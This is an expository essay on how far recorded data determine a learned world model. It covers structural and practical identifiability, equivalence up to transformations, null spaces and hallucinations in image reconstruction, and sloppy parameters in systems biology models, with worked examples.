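# How underdetermined is a world model learned only from recorded data?

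## What it means for data to leave a model undetermined

A world model predicts how a system's state changes over time, ideally also in response to actions. An agent with a good world model can compare actions before taking any of them. The atmospheric models behind weather forecasts are world models, and so are neural networks that predict the next frame of a video or the next position of a robot arm. AI researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions jointly. Its definition is broad enough to cover them all: anything a system has learned about how its surroundings are arranged, what condition they are in or how they change counts as a world model, if it helps the system to understand, predict or decide.

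Many world models learn from recorded data, which someone collected before training, so the learner cannot choose what to do or measure. Some recorded data are passive, such as video without a record of the actions behind it. Other data pair each observation with an action, such as the camera images and motor commands from a robot that a person steers remotely. These data also depend on the behaviour policy, the rule the operator or program used to choose actions.

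A record is usually consistent with more than one model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the textbook example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it doesn't settle whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. A second copy of the receipt would add no information.

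### What an unlimited record could settle

A record may be too short or too noisy to determine a model, or it may contain the wrong kind of data, in which case collecting more of the same does not help. Economists have distinguished these two problems since 1949, when Tjalling Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts how Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Whatever this researcher still could not work out is an identification problem. Manski's example is a survey in which some people do not answer. More interviews produce more answers but also more gaps, so if nobody knows why people decline, the population average stays uncertain at any sample size, though better data might help.

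Two models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything that a given way of collecting data could record. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that meets the stated assumptions and is consistent with the data-generating distribution. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines identifiability for a whole model. Each setting θ of its parameters implies a probability distribution P_θ over the observations, and the model is identifiable when no two settings imply the same distribution.

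Observationally equivalent models are in an exact tie, so no amount of further data of the same kind could separate them. This is called structural non-identifiability, a concept that *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* (2022) traces to work by Bellman and Åström in 1970. In a near tie, or practical non-identifiability, the models make different predictions about the recorded kind of data, but the differences are too small to detect given the noise and the sample size. More data of the same kind can break a near tie between two given models.

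### A record that fixes only a product

Take two amplifiers wired in series inside a closed box. The first multiplies its input by a, the second by b, and a technician has logged the input x and the output y many times:

y = a·b·x

Suppose the model is y = abx and the recorded data follow y = 6x. Then a = 2 with b = 3 fits every entry, as does a = 1 with b = 6 or a = 0.5 with b = 12. Random noise on the output does not change this, because the probability of any reading depends on a and b only through their product. A million more readings would make it possible to estimate the product very precisely, but not to tell which pair of values produced it.

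Preston and colleagues explain the general pattern with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about each direction in which the parameters could move. Here the output's sensitivity to a is bx and its sensitivity to b is ax. The matrix is therefore a positive number, which grows with the number of readings, times the array with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). The determinant of that array is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so the data contain no information about one direction, which raises a and lowers b in proportion. Information typically grows in proportion to the number of readings, but in this direction it stays at zero however many readings there are.

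A small change to the box can make the candidates' predictions nearly identical instead of exactly identical. If the first amplifier leaks a faint distorted signal past the second, the output becomes y = abx + 0.001·ax². The candidate (a = 2, b = 3) then predicts 6x + 0.002x², and (a = 1, b = 6) predicts 6x + 0.001x². At x = 1 the predictions differ by 0.001. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the technician needs about 40,000 readings at x = 1 for that difference to equal two standard errors. At x = 10 the difference is 0.1, and four readings are enough. A learner with only the log can't choose to take readings at x = 10 and is limited to the inputs already recorded.

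The two problems need different remedies, and confusing them wastes effort. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) warns that sampling more densely or for longer cannot fix a structural problem, whereas measuring an additional variable may. In the original box, one reading of ax, the signal between the two amplifiers, would give a and then b.

Near ties are harder to define than exact ones. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted mathematical definition, and any working definition requires someone to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Some near ties also remain however precise the data become. In *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, Wolf and Read (2025)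 discuss a case described by the philosopher Pitts, in which one theory has a massless particle and its rivals give that particle different small masses. If the massless theory is right, precise enough data can rule out any particular nonzero mass, but some smaller mass will always fit the data.

Wolf and Read argue that dark energy, the unknown component behind the universe's accelerating expansion, is in the same position. Two of the models they discuss share the same leading terms, which govern all of dark energy's behavior so far. Over times comparable to the universe's lifespan, one model predicts an abrupt collapse and the other a gentle end to the acceleration.

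### The answer depends on the question

Suppose the first amplifier has a knob that changes a. Turning it is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Doubling a gives 4·3·x = 12x under a = 2, b = 3 and 2·6·x = 12x under a = 1, b = 6, so the two candidates still agree. Adding 1 to a gives 3·3·x = 9x under the first candidate and 2·6·x = 12x under the second.

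So the same record, with the same exact tie, determines the effect of doubling a but not the effect of adding 1 to it. It also determines the output for any new input, as long as nobody touches the knob. We can therefore say how underdetermined the model is only for a specified question.

A definition by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, which Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, take as their starting point, builds the question in. Let P(M) be the distribution of observations that a model M implies, and Q(M) the model's answer to a question Q. The question is identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if for any two models that satisfy the assumptions

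P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

Doubling a passes this test because its answer, 2abx, depends only on the product ab. Adding 1 to a fails because its answer, (a + 1)bx = (6 + b)x, also depends on b, which the record does not determine.

The assumptions matter as much as the recorded data. If a data sheet gives b = 3, every question about the box has a single answer. If it guarantees only that a lies between 1 and 2, then b lies between 3 and 6, and adding 1 to a gives an output between 9x and 12x. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. Manski recommends that researchers report the range, and he knows of no serious foundation for believing that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data and assumptions is more likely to be true. Training still normally returns one model,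 and which one depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the training data equally well.

Identifiability means that the data distribution determines a unique answer, but it does not guarantee that anyone can estimate that answer from a finite record. Maclaren and Nicholson show that an identifiable quantity can depend discontinuously on that distribution, so an arbitrarily small error in the distribution can produce a large error in the answer.

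### Differences that change no answer

Some models differ only in how they label the same objects. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another model does the reverse. Their parameters differ, but if we swap the slots in the actions too, so that "push the object in slot one" becomes "push the object in slot two", the models can make identical predictions and lead to identical decisions.

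To handle such cases Kori and Russo give two definitions. Let 𝔚 be a class of candidate world models, 𝔇 a data regime (what gets recorded, and how), and P_𝔇(W) the distribution of observations that a model W implies under that regime. The class is strongly identifiable if, for any two of its members,

P_𝔇(W₁) = P_𝔇(W₂) ⇒ W₁ = W₂.

They consider this rarely the right target, since it counts the swapped slots as a failure. The class is identifiable up to an equivalence ~ if

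P_𝔇(W₁) = P_𝔇(W₂) ⇒ W₁ ~ W₂,

where W₁ ~ W₂ means that the models differ only by transformations that leave intact whatever the world model has to get right.

Rotation is another such transformation. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study a method that trains a network to turn observations into lists of numbers. The method gives related views, such as nearby video frames, similar lists and makes the lists as a whole follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If the world's hidden variables are also Gaussian and evolve in a suitably simple way, the best possible network recovers them up to a rotation or reflection, like an accurate map with north pointing sideways. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with the rotated variables gives the same actions and the same score, provided rotation doesn't change how plans are scored.

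That proviso rules out some costs. A cost that depends on the state only through its distance from the origin satisfies it, but one that penalises height alone does not, unless we rotate the cost along with the state. Kori and Russo state the same requirement more generally. The guarantee for decisions holds only if a single transformation maps the states, the actions and their effects, and the utilities together.

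In the amplifier example, whether (2, 3) and (1, 6) count as the same model depends on the choice of ~. They are one model written in two ways if a and b are internal weights that nobody will ever adjust, but they are different models if a has a knob that someone can turn. The log is the same in both cases, so the choice of ~ must be based on how people will use the model.

### The philosophers' version and the narrower one

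Philosophers have long discussed how evidence can leave a theory underdetermined. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that experiments test hypotheses only in groups, so a failed prediction shows that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong but not which one. When Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, the result counted against Newton's particle theory as a whole, but Duhem thought physicists could have kept the particles and changed other assumptions. W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 to all knowledge, which he pictured as a web that touches experience only at its edges.

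A tie between world models is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls contrastive underdetermination, where the same evidence supports more than one theory. In Bas van Fraassen's well-known example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at constant velocity. Critics reply that the motion is an unnecessary addition that a sensible physicist would drop. John Norton, whom Wolf and Read cite, suspects more generally that theories that provably make the same predictions may be two formulations of one theory. Quine had proposed that two formulations express the same theory if reinterpreting the predicates of one turns it into the other. Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, objects that this test mishandles important cases. Defining ~ for world models raises the same difficulty, though a model's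 intended use gives some guidance.

Many philosophers decline to worry about rival theories that nobody has produced. Philip Kitcher answered the sceptic, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Kyle Stanford thinks the history of science supports more concern, because scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that their existing evidence supported just as well. He sees no reason to think the present is different.

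Identifiability analysis addresses a smaller problem. The analyst first fixes a class of candidate models and a measurement scheme. Whether two candidates would produce the same measurements is then a mathematical question, which software can often answer. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) works through a model with two linked compartments. Observing the central compartment makes the model globally identifiable, meaning that no rival setting exists. Observing the peripheral compartment makes it only locally identifiable, which rules out nearby rivals but not distant ones. When a model fails the check, the analysis can also produce the specific rival that Kitcher demands, such as a = 1, b = 6 in the amplifier example.

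A proof of identifiability covers only the models in the class, so it doesn't rule out Stanford's unconceived alternatives, which are by definition outside it. A proof that two models in the class are exactly tied still holds when the class is enlarged, because adding models doesn't remove either of them.

### Where ties come from

Ties between world models have at least five sources, and they call for different remedies.

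Measurement can discard information. In a photograph, an object looks the same as one twice as large and twice as far away, and using a sharper camera in the same place would not remove the ambiguity.

Parameters can be insensitive, meaning that large changes to them barely change the output. Preston and colleagues give the example f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ, where increasing θ from 1,000 to 2,000 changes the output from 1.001 to 1.0005, a difference most instruments would miss. This is harmless while predictions stay in the same range, but they warn that a parameter that doesn't matter in the training context can become critical at prediction time.

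Different mechanisms can produce the same record. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, gives the example of the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. The indicators of bad air correlated strongly with outbreaks, and the theory persisted even as evidence for germs mounted. The paper argues that evidence from such indirect indicators is always compatible with several conflicting accounts of the mechanism.

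Recorded data may not show the full state. A single frame of a ball in mid-air, for example, doesn't show whether the ball is moving left or right. More generally, a learner that sees only pixels has to infer the variables behind them, and without further assumptions, many different sets of variables would reproduce the same pixels.

The last source of ambiguity is actions the agent has not tried. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an agent's world model can be exact for everything the agent has done and ambiguous only about what it has not done, and that any number of further episodes of the same behaviour may not remove this ambiguity. If the agent has tried an action only slightly, competing models fit the data almost equally well instead of exactly equally well. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, show that where the recorded actions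 barely vary in some direction, a model can have a small training error but a much larger error in predicting what other actions would have done.

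## Measurements that discard information: lessons from inverse problems

Working out what an instrument will record from a known object is a forward problem. An inverse problem goes the other way and recovers the cause x from a measurement

y = A(x) + e,

where A describes how the instrument responds and e is noise. A CT scanner, for example, records how much X-ray passes through a patient along many lines, and software infers the tissue. The mathematics assumes that we know A. Most learners of world models know less than that, but the assumption lets us work out exactly what a measurement leaves open.

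In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, be unique, and depend continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Existence is the least troublesome of the three. If a surveyor measures gravity twice at the same spot and noise makes the readings differ, no arrangement of rock underground would produce both, so the surveyor usually accepts the arrangement that fits best. Uniqueness and continuity also fail in gravity surveys. When uniqueness fails, different causes produce exactly the same reading, and when continuity fails, very different causes produce almost the same reading.

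### Two balls with the same gravity

Suppose a ball of dense rock lies under flat ground, with its centre 200 m down. It could have a radius of 50 m and a density 800 kg/m³ above that of the surrounding rock. It could also have a radius of 100 m and a density contrast of only 100 kg/m³. The excess mass, which is volume times contrast, is the same in both cases:

(4/3)π × 50³ × 800 = (4/3)π × 100³ × 100 ≈ 4.19 × 10⁸ kg.

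The University of Alberta's *Gravity anomalies of some simple shapes* (2006) gives the extra downward pull at a distance x along the surface from the point above the centre as

g(x) = GMz / (x² + z²)^(3/2),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the excess mass and z the depth of the centre. Neither the radius nor the density appears separately. Both balls add about 7 × 10⁻⁷ m/s² directly overhead, roughly one part in 14 million of ordinary gravity, and half as much 153 m to the side. They agree at every other surface point too, so the tie is exact. A borehole drilled to 120 m above the centre would break it. The large ball begins at 100 m, so the drill would bring up 20 m of denser rock, while the small ball begins at 150 m and the drill would miss it.

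*A closed-form energy-minimization basis for gravity field source estimation* (2008) traces the ambiguity to Newton, who showed that a uniform spherical shell has the same external gravity as a point of equal mass at its centre.

Subtracting the large ball from the small one leaves a core of radius 50 m with a contrast of +700 kg/m³, inside a shell extending to 100 m with a contrast of −100 kg/m³. Its total mass is zero, and it produces no gravity outside itself. Blakely calls such a density pattern an "annihilator", and we can add any multiple of it to a solution without changing the fit. Adding half of this one to the large ball gives a core of 450 kg/m³ in a shell of 50 kg/m³. The choice extends well beyond nested balls, since Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010), in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem*, show that the patterns with no external gravity form an infinite-dimensional space.

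Assumptions can restore a unique answer. If we know that the body is a ball with a contrast of 800 kg/m³, its radius must be 50 m. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) cites a more general uniqueness theorem for bodies of known, constant contrast in which a straight line from the centre of gravity to any point of the body stays inside it. The condition on shape matters because, as Smith points out in *A uniqueness theorem concerning gravity fields*, different bodies can share an external field even when their density is prescribed. A hollow shell with a contrast of 800 kg/m³, an outer radius of 100 m and a thickness of about 4.4 m would have the same external field as both balls.

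Some conclusions require very little information beyond the measurements. *Unique geologic insights from nonunique gravity and magnetic interpretation* notes that gravity data determine the total anomalous mass, such as the mass missing from a basin filled with light sediment.

Continuity fails for fine detail. Suppose dense and light patches alternate in a thin layer 200 m down, with a distance λ from one dense patch to the next. The ripple they cause in gravity is e^(−2π·200/λ) times as strong at the surface as at the layer. At λ = 1,000 m, 28% of it survives. At λ = 100 m, only about 3.5 millionths does, so reconstructing the layer from surface readings would multiply errors at that wavelength by nearly 300,000. The multiplier grows without limit as the pattern gets finer.

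### Singular values

If A is linear, so that the effects of separate causes simply add, we can write it as a matrix. The singular value decomposition then sorts the possible changes to x by how strongly they affect the reading. It supplies perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of unknowns and matching perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of readings, all of length one, with

A vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ.

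The numbers sᵢ, which are never negative, are the singular values. Suppose x contains an amount cᵢ of direction vᵢ. The reading then contains sᵢcᵢ + eᵢ along uᵢ, where eᵢ is the noise in that direction, and dividing by sᵢ gives the estimate cᵢ + eᵢ/sᵢ. A small singular value therefore multiplies the noise by a large number, 1/sᵢ. A singular value of zero leaves nothing to divide, and cᵢ could be anything. The directions that A sends to zero span the null space, the set of changes to the unknown that leave the noise-free measurement unchanged. (If every reading has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², then sᵢ²/σ² is the Fisher information along vᵢ.)

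Take two sources with strengths x₁ and x₂, and two sensors so close together that they pick up nearly the same mixture:

y₁ = x₁ + 0.98x₂
y₂ = 0.98x₁ + x₂

The singular values are 1.98, for the direction in which both sources rise together, and 0.02, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. If the true strengths are (3, 1), the noise-free readings are 3.98 and 3.94. Errors of +0.02 and −0.02, about half a percent of each reading, change them to 4.00 and 3.92. The exact solution is then (4, 0), which puts the second source's strength at zero.

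### Regularisation picks an answer

The standard defence is to add a penalty that discourages wild solutions. Tikhonov regularisation chooses the x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. In each direction this replaces the multiplier 1/sᵢ with sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for the weak direction drops from 50 to 1.9. The noise-free readings now give (2.03, 1.96) and the noisy ones (2.07, 1.92). The estimate barely moves, but it is a long way from (3, 1) in both cases.

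Now put the two sensors in exactly the same place, so that both read x₁ + x₂ = 4. The smaller singular value becomes zero, and every pair that adds up to 4 fits perfectly. As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalty alone decides which pair comes out:

| Penalty | Solution | Readings it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² | (2, 2) | 4 and 4 |
| x₁² + 3x₂² | (3, 1) | 4 and 4 |
| 3x₁² + x₂² | (1, 3) | 4 and 4 |

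The second penalty happens to recover the truth, but nothing in the readings favours it over the third. A good reason to use it, such as knowing that the second source is usually the weaker, would have to come from outside the readings. The same goes for a general preference for small or simple solutions.

### Reporting only what the data determine

In the late 1960s the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proposed a different response, which was to estimate averages of the unknown rather than its value at each point. *A computationally feasible approximate resolution matrix for seismic inverse problems* (Minkoff, 1996) summarises their argument that solutions are generally not unique at each point but may still have unique averages.

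Suppose each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknown m(r) over depth r, so that yₖ = ∫Kₖ(r)m(r)dr. Multiply each measurement by a number aₖ and add them up:

Σ aₖyₖ = ∫ R(r)m(r)dr, where R(r) = Σ aₖKₖ(r).

The left-hand side contains only data, so every m that fits the data exactly gives the same value for the right-hand side. The analyst chooses the multipliers so that R, the resolving kernel, has unit area and forms as narrow a peak as possible around the depth of interest. The sum is then a local average of m over roughly the width of the peak.

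With the two sensors slightly apart, the estimate of x₁ is 25.25y₁ − 24.75y₂, which multiplies independent noise in the readings by about 35. The estimate of the average of x₁ and x₂ is 0.2525(y₁ + y₂), which multiplies the noise by only 0.36. When the sensors coincide, no combination of the readings gives x₁, but the average is still 2, as it is for all three solutions in the table. In general, for a linear A, a weighted sum w·x is identifiable from the data if and only if w is perpendicular to the null space of A.

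Masters and Gubbins (2003) apply the method to the density of the Earth's interior, using the frequencies at which the whole planet vibrates. Those frequencies also depend on the speeds of two kinds of seismic wave. The multipliers must therefore also make the kernels for the two wave speeds as close to zero as possible, so that neither speed contaminates the density average. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) use a modern variant to map resolution in three dimensions. They fit a three-dimensional Gaussian to each averaging kernel and measure how far it extends in each direction.

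Narrower kernels usually need larger multipliers of opposite sign, which amplify noise, so finer resolution makes the estimate less precise. Treating a local average as the value at the target depth also assumes that the unknown varies little within the kernel. A layer of very dense rock next to a layer of very light rock can average to an ordinary density.

### Images with invented detail

Most users of a medical scanner want a picture rather than a list of averages, and a picture must have some value along every direction, including those the scanner did not measure.

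An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, from broad variations in brightness to fine edges. Recording all of them is slow. If the scanner records a fifth of them, an image with N pixels has N/5 measurements and a null space of at least 4N/5 dimensions. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that so few measurements generally can't determine the image, even without noise. The software therefore needs a prior, an assumption about what images look like. Older methods assume that images are sparse, with few non-zero components in a suitable description. Neural networks learn a prior from examples, typically pairs of incomplete measurements and complete images.

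In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six image-reconstruction networks in three ways. First, they searched for tiny changes to the input that would damage the output most, and found changes almost invisible to the eye that produced serious and sometimes believable artefacts. Then they inserted playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" into images. A network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost these details completely, although another preserved them well without having trained on anything similar. Finally, they supplied more measurements than the networks had trained on, and several networks produced worse images.

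Sparsity-based methods withstood the same small changes, so Antun and colleagues concluded that the networks, not the underlying problem, were at fault. The comparison was somewhat lopsided, because the search had tailored the changes to the networks. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* reports a later study by Darestani and colleagues, who found that traditional methods were also sensitive and that the networks were more robust.

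*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) moved the argument from particular networks to the null space, or kernel. Its central result applies to any reconstruction method and has a short proof. Let d be a detail that barely registers, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ with δ small. Suppose a method recovers the image x + d to within δ, and that changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times as much. A scan of someone who has the image x without the detail, with noise no larger than δ, gives an input within 2δ of the first one. The new output is then within 2Lδ of the first output and within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, so the method adds the detail to an image of someone who doesn't have it.

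Researchers call this false but realistic detail a hallucination. The method in the proof can be perfectly stable and still produce it. To tell x from x + d, the method would need L to be at least roughly ‖d‖/δ, and then a trace of noise could make the detail appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues call this an accuracy-stability trade-off.

They illustrated the theorem by training a network to recover a brain image with two additions, a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the null space and a thumb that did not. The simulated scanner recorded 20% of the frequencies. When they gave the network measurements of the plain brain, its reconstruction included the Mickey Mouse figure but not the thumb.

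Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that if two realistic images a distance D apart both fit a measurement, any single image that a method returns must be at least D/2 from one of them. This limit depends only on the instrument, the noise and the range of realistic images, not on the method. Conversely, they prove that if a method's output always fits the measurement to within the noise level ε, it can invent only details that change the measurement by 2ε or less.

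They tested what an eightfold-accelerated brain scan might miss by taking a pineal cyst from one patient's image, keeping only the part in the null space, and blending it into another patient's image. The result still looked like a real brain with a cyst, but its measurements were almost the same as those of the unaltered image. From the two sets of measurements, a standard network produced nearly identical pictures, neither showing a cyst. If the second patient had really had the cyst, the scan would have shown healthy tissue. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements, and its null-space part no longer looked like the original, so no method that fits the data could have invented that mass.

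Satellite images gave similar results. Iagaru and colleagues tried to erase a group of houses through changes in the null space alone, but could only blur them. Such changes could, however, make buildings look intact or dilapidated, so the low-resolution image does not determine the buildings' condition.

Checking a reconstruction against the measurement doesn't expose invented detail of this kind, because the reconstruction fits the measurement by construction. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) notes that standard scores for image quality and realism also don't directly test whether visible details match the true object. *CHEM* (2025) describes an alternative that splits the image with the singular value decomposition and compares its null-space part with the truth. This works for evaluating a method on known cases, but not in a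 clinic, where nobody has the true image. The pasting test needs only the measurements, a library of real details and a known linear A.

### When a learned prior is right on average

Learned priors can still be useful, because anatomy is regular and much of an image can often be inferred from the part that was measured. Iagaru and colleagues, for example, shrank handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first hundred test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had not trained on. The shrinking does have a null space, but no two images in the collection differ by an element of it, so each small image matched only one original in the collection. Once they added noise, similar digits became compatible with the same small image, and the networks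 began to add false strokes, in one case turning a 4 into a 9.

Where ties remain, the prior decides the odds. For the two balls, which predict identical readings y, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(small | y) / P(large | y) = P(small) / P(large).

Suppose nine in ten of the bodies that produce this gravity in a mining district are the small, dense kind. Always guessing a radius of 50 m is then right nine times in ten, with an average error of 5 m. A method that minimises the average squared error would give 55 m, a radius that no body in the district has. In images, this averaging causes blur, and a method that avoids the blur has to fill in details that will sometimes be wrong.

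Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Kernel Sizes* that even the average error of any method must be at least half the average distance between objects that share a measurement. Two bodies picked at random from the district differ in radius by 9 m on average, so no method can have an average error below 4.5 m. Always guessing 50 m gives an average error of 5 m, which is close to the best possible.

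The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. In a district where the two kinds of body are equally common, the same guess has an average error of 25 m, though the gravity readings over each body would be the same as before. The guarantee also applies to the average over the population, not to each case. A method that misses one rare cyst in a thousand scans can have an excellent average error, but that average wouldn't reassure a doctor looking for cysts. *The troublesome kernel*, by Gottschling and colleagues, proves that a network with low error on a finite training set can still invent detail in the wider class of images the set came from. It also proves that, given enough information about a suitable class, there are networks that avoid this.

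MRI researchers can estimate the odds because they have fully sampled scans to train on, and the mining company can drill some of its deposits. A learner whose whole record came through one instrument has no such examples. The distribution of the measurements y depends on x only through A(x), so two populations that differ only in the null space produce records with the same distribution, however long the records are. To learn the odds, the learner would need fuller measurements of at least some cases, or a second instrument with a different null space.

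## Parameters the data barely constrain: lessons from systems biology

Systems biologists build mathematical models of living cells, which are small world models that can predict, for example, what a drug would do to a cell. They often know which reactions take place but not how fast each one runs, whereas geophysicists and radiologists know how their instruments work and want to find the object they are measuring. Many of the unknown reaction speeds affect the measurements so little that very different values fit almost equally well.

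### From reactions to rate equations

Cells respond to the hormone erythropoietin partly through a protein called STAT. The hormone's receptor activates STAT, two active molecules join into a pair, and the pair enters the nucleus. There it splits up, becomes inactive and returns to the start of the cycle. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, describe the cycle with one equation for each form of the protein:

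dx₁/dt = −p₁x₁u + 2p₄x₄*
dx₂/dt = p₁x₁u − p₂x₂²
dx₃/dt = ½p₂x₂² − p₃x₃
dx₄/dt = p₃x₃ − p₄x₄*

Here x₁ is inactive STAT, x₂ is active STAT, x₃ and x₄ are pairs of STAT molecules outside and inside the nucleus, and u is the measured activity of the receptor. The star marks an earlier value of x₄, because the last step takes time. The speed of each reaction is a rate constant p times the concentrations of the molecules that take part in it. Pairing needs two active molecules, so its term contains x₂ squared.

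The laboratory could measure only two combinations of the four forms: active STAT outside the nucleus, y₁ = s₁(x₂ + 2x₃), and all STAT outside the nucleus, y₂ = s₂(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃). Both readings were in arbitrary units, so the scaling factors s₁ and s₂ are unknown too. With the four rate constants and the starting concentration x₁(0), that makes seven unknown numbers.

To fit the model, a computer tries a set of values θ, solves the equations and calculates the misfit

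χ²(θ) = Σ [(measured − predicted) / σ]²,

where σ is the measurement error. It then adjusts θ until the misfit stops falling.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

A smaller model shows why a good fit can leave its constants uncertain. Suppose a sample contains one unit each of two substances that decay at rates k₁ and k₂, and an instrument records how much remains in total:

y(t) = exp(−k₁t) + exp(−k₂t).

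The curve starts at 2 whatever the rates are. Moving (k₁, k₂) from (1.1, 1.1) to (1.0, 1.2) changes it by at most about 0.0045. An equally long move to (1.2, 1.2) changes it by up to about 0.064, 14 times as much. If each reading has an error of 0.01, one well-timed reading would usually be enough to detect the move to (1.2, 1.2). The move to (1.0, 1.2) would need about 20 readings, all taken when the difference is largest, for that difference to reach two standard errors.

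To see the reason, write a for the average of the two rates and d for half their difference. Then

y(t) = 2 exp(−at) cosh(dt) ≈ 2 exp(−at)(1 + d²t²/2).

A change in a alters the curve proportionally, but the curve depends on d only through d², so a small difference between the rates barely affects it. The data therefore determine the sum of the rates well but their difference poorly.

The Fisher information matrix does this analysis for any number of parameters. Its entry for parameters j and k is the expected value of

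(∂ log p / ∂θⱼ) × (∂ log p / ∂θₖ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the data. For readings with independent Gaussian errors of size σ, this becomes

Iⱼₖ = (1/σ²) Σ (∂y/∂θⱼ)(∂y/∂θₖ),

with the sum running over all the readings. The eigenvectors of the matrix are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each has an eigenvalue λ. A small step of length d along an eigenvector raises the expected misfit by λd², so the data fix the position along that direction to within roughly 1/√λ. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff and directions with small ones sloppy.

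When the rates are 1.0 and 1.2 and equally precise readings are spread along the whole curve, the two eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 170. The estimate is therefore about 13 times less precise along the sloppy direction than along the other. The sloppy direction corresponds closely to the difference between the rates.

Whether that matters depends on the question. Suppose a chemist removes the second substance and asks how much of the first will remain. The answer is exp(−1.1t) for one candidate and exp(−1.0t) for the other. These differ by up to 0.035, nearly eight times the largest difference between the candidates' totals.

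### Loose constants and tight predictions

Brown, Hill and colleagues, in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, modelled rat tumour cells that multiply when given the growth factor EGF and turn into nerve-like cells when given another, NGF. Both growth factors activate a protein called Erk, EGF briefly and NGF for much longer. The model has 28 equations and 48 rate constants, and they fitted it to 68 data points.

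No single set of constants was very trustworthy, so the researchers collected many. A program sampled the possible values at random, spending more time where the model fit the data better, and they kept 704 independent sets. If the model produced similar results with all the sets, they treated the result as a prediction.

The researchers used the model to predict what would happen if a drug blocked PI3K, a protein on a side branch that dampens Erk. They had thought that EGF might then activate Erk for long enough to turn the cells into nerve-like ones. The model predicted that it would not, and an experiment with the drug matched this prediction. Yet the fit had left each of the model's 48 constants with a 95% interval spanning more than a factor of 50 (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007, *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*).

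Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely someone would have to measure the constants one by one to predict Erk's response equally well. Only 24 of the 48 affect this prediction.

| Source of the constants | Precision of each constant | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting all of them together to 14 experiments | Worse than a factor of 50 | Tight |
| Measuring all 24 separately | Within 25% | Tight |
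| Measuring 23 and guessing one | High for 23, within a total range of 1,000 for one | Too vague to be useful |

The guessed constant in the last row is the rate at which one protein, Raf1, activates another, Mek. Leaving out any of about 18 of the 24 would have been similarly harmful. The separate measurements were hypothetical, but the comparison is striking because even the guessed constant had a narrower range than in the joint fit.

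The decaying substances show how this can happen. A joint fit might allow each rate to lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2, but only in pairs that add up to about 2.2, so every allowed pair gives nearly the same curve. Two separate measurements with the same ranges also allow (1.2, 1.2), which gives a visibly different one. In general, if g is a prediction and the uncertainties are small, its variance is approximately

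Σ (∇g · vᵢ)² / λᵢ,

where vᵢ are the eigenvectors and ∇g lists how strongly g depends on each parameter. A sloppy direction adds a lot of uncertainty only if the prediction depends on it.

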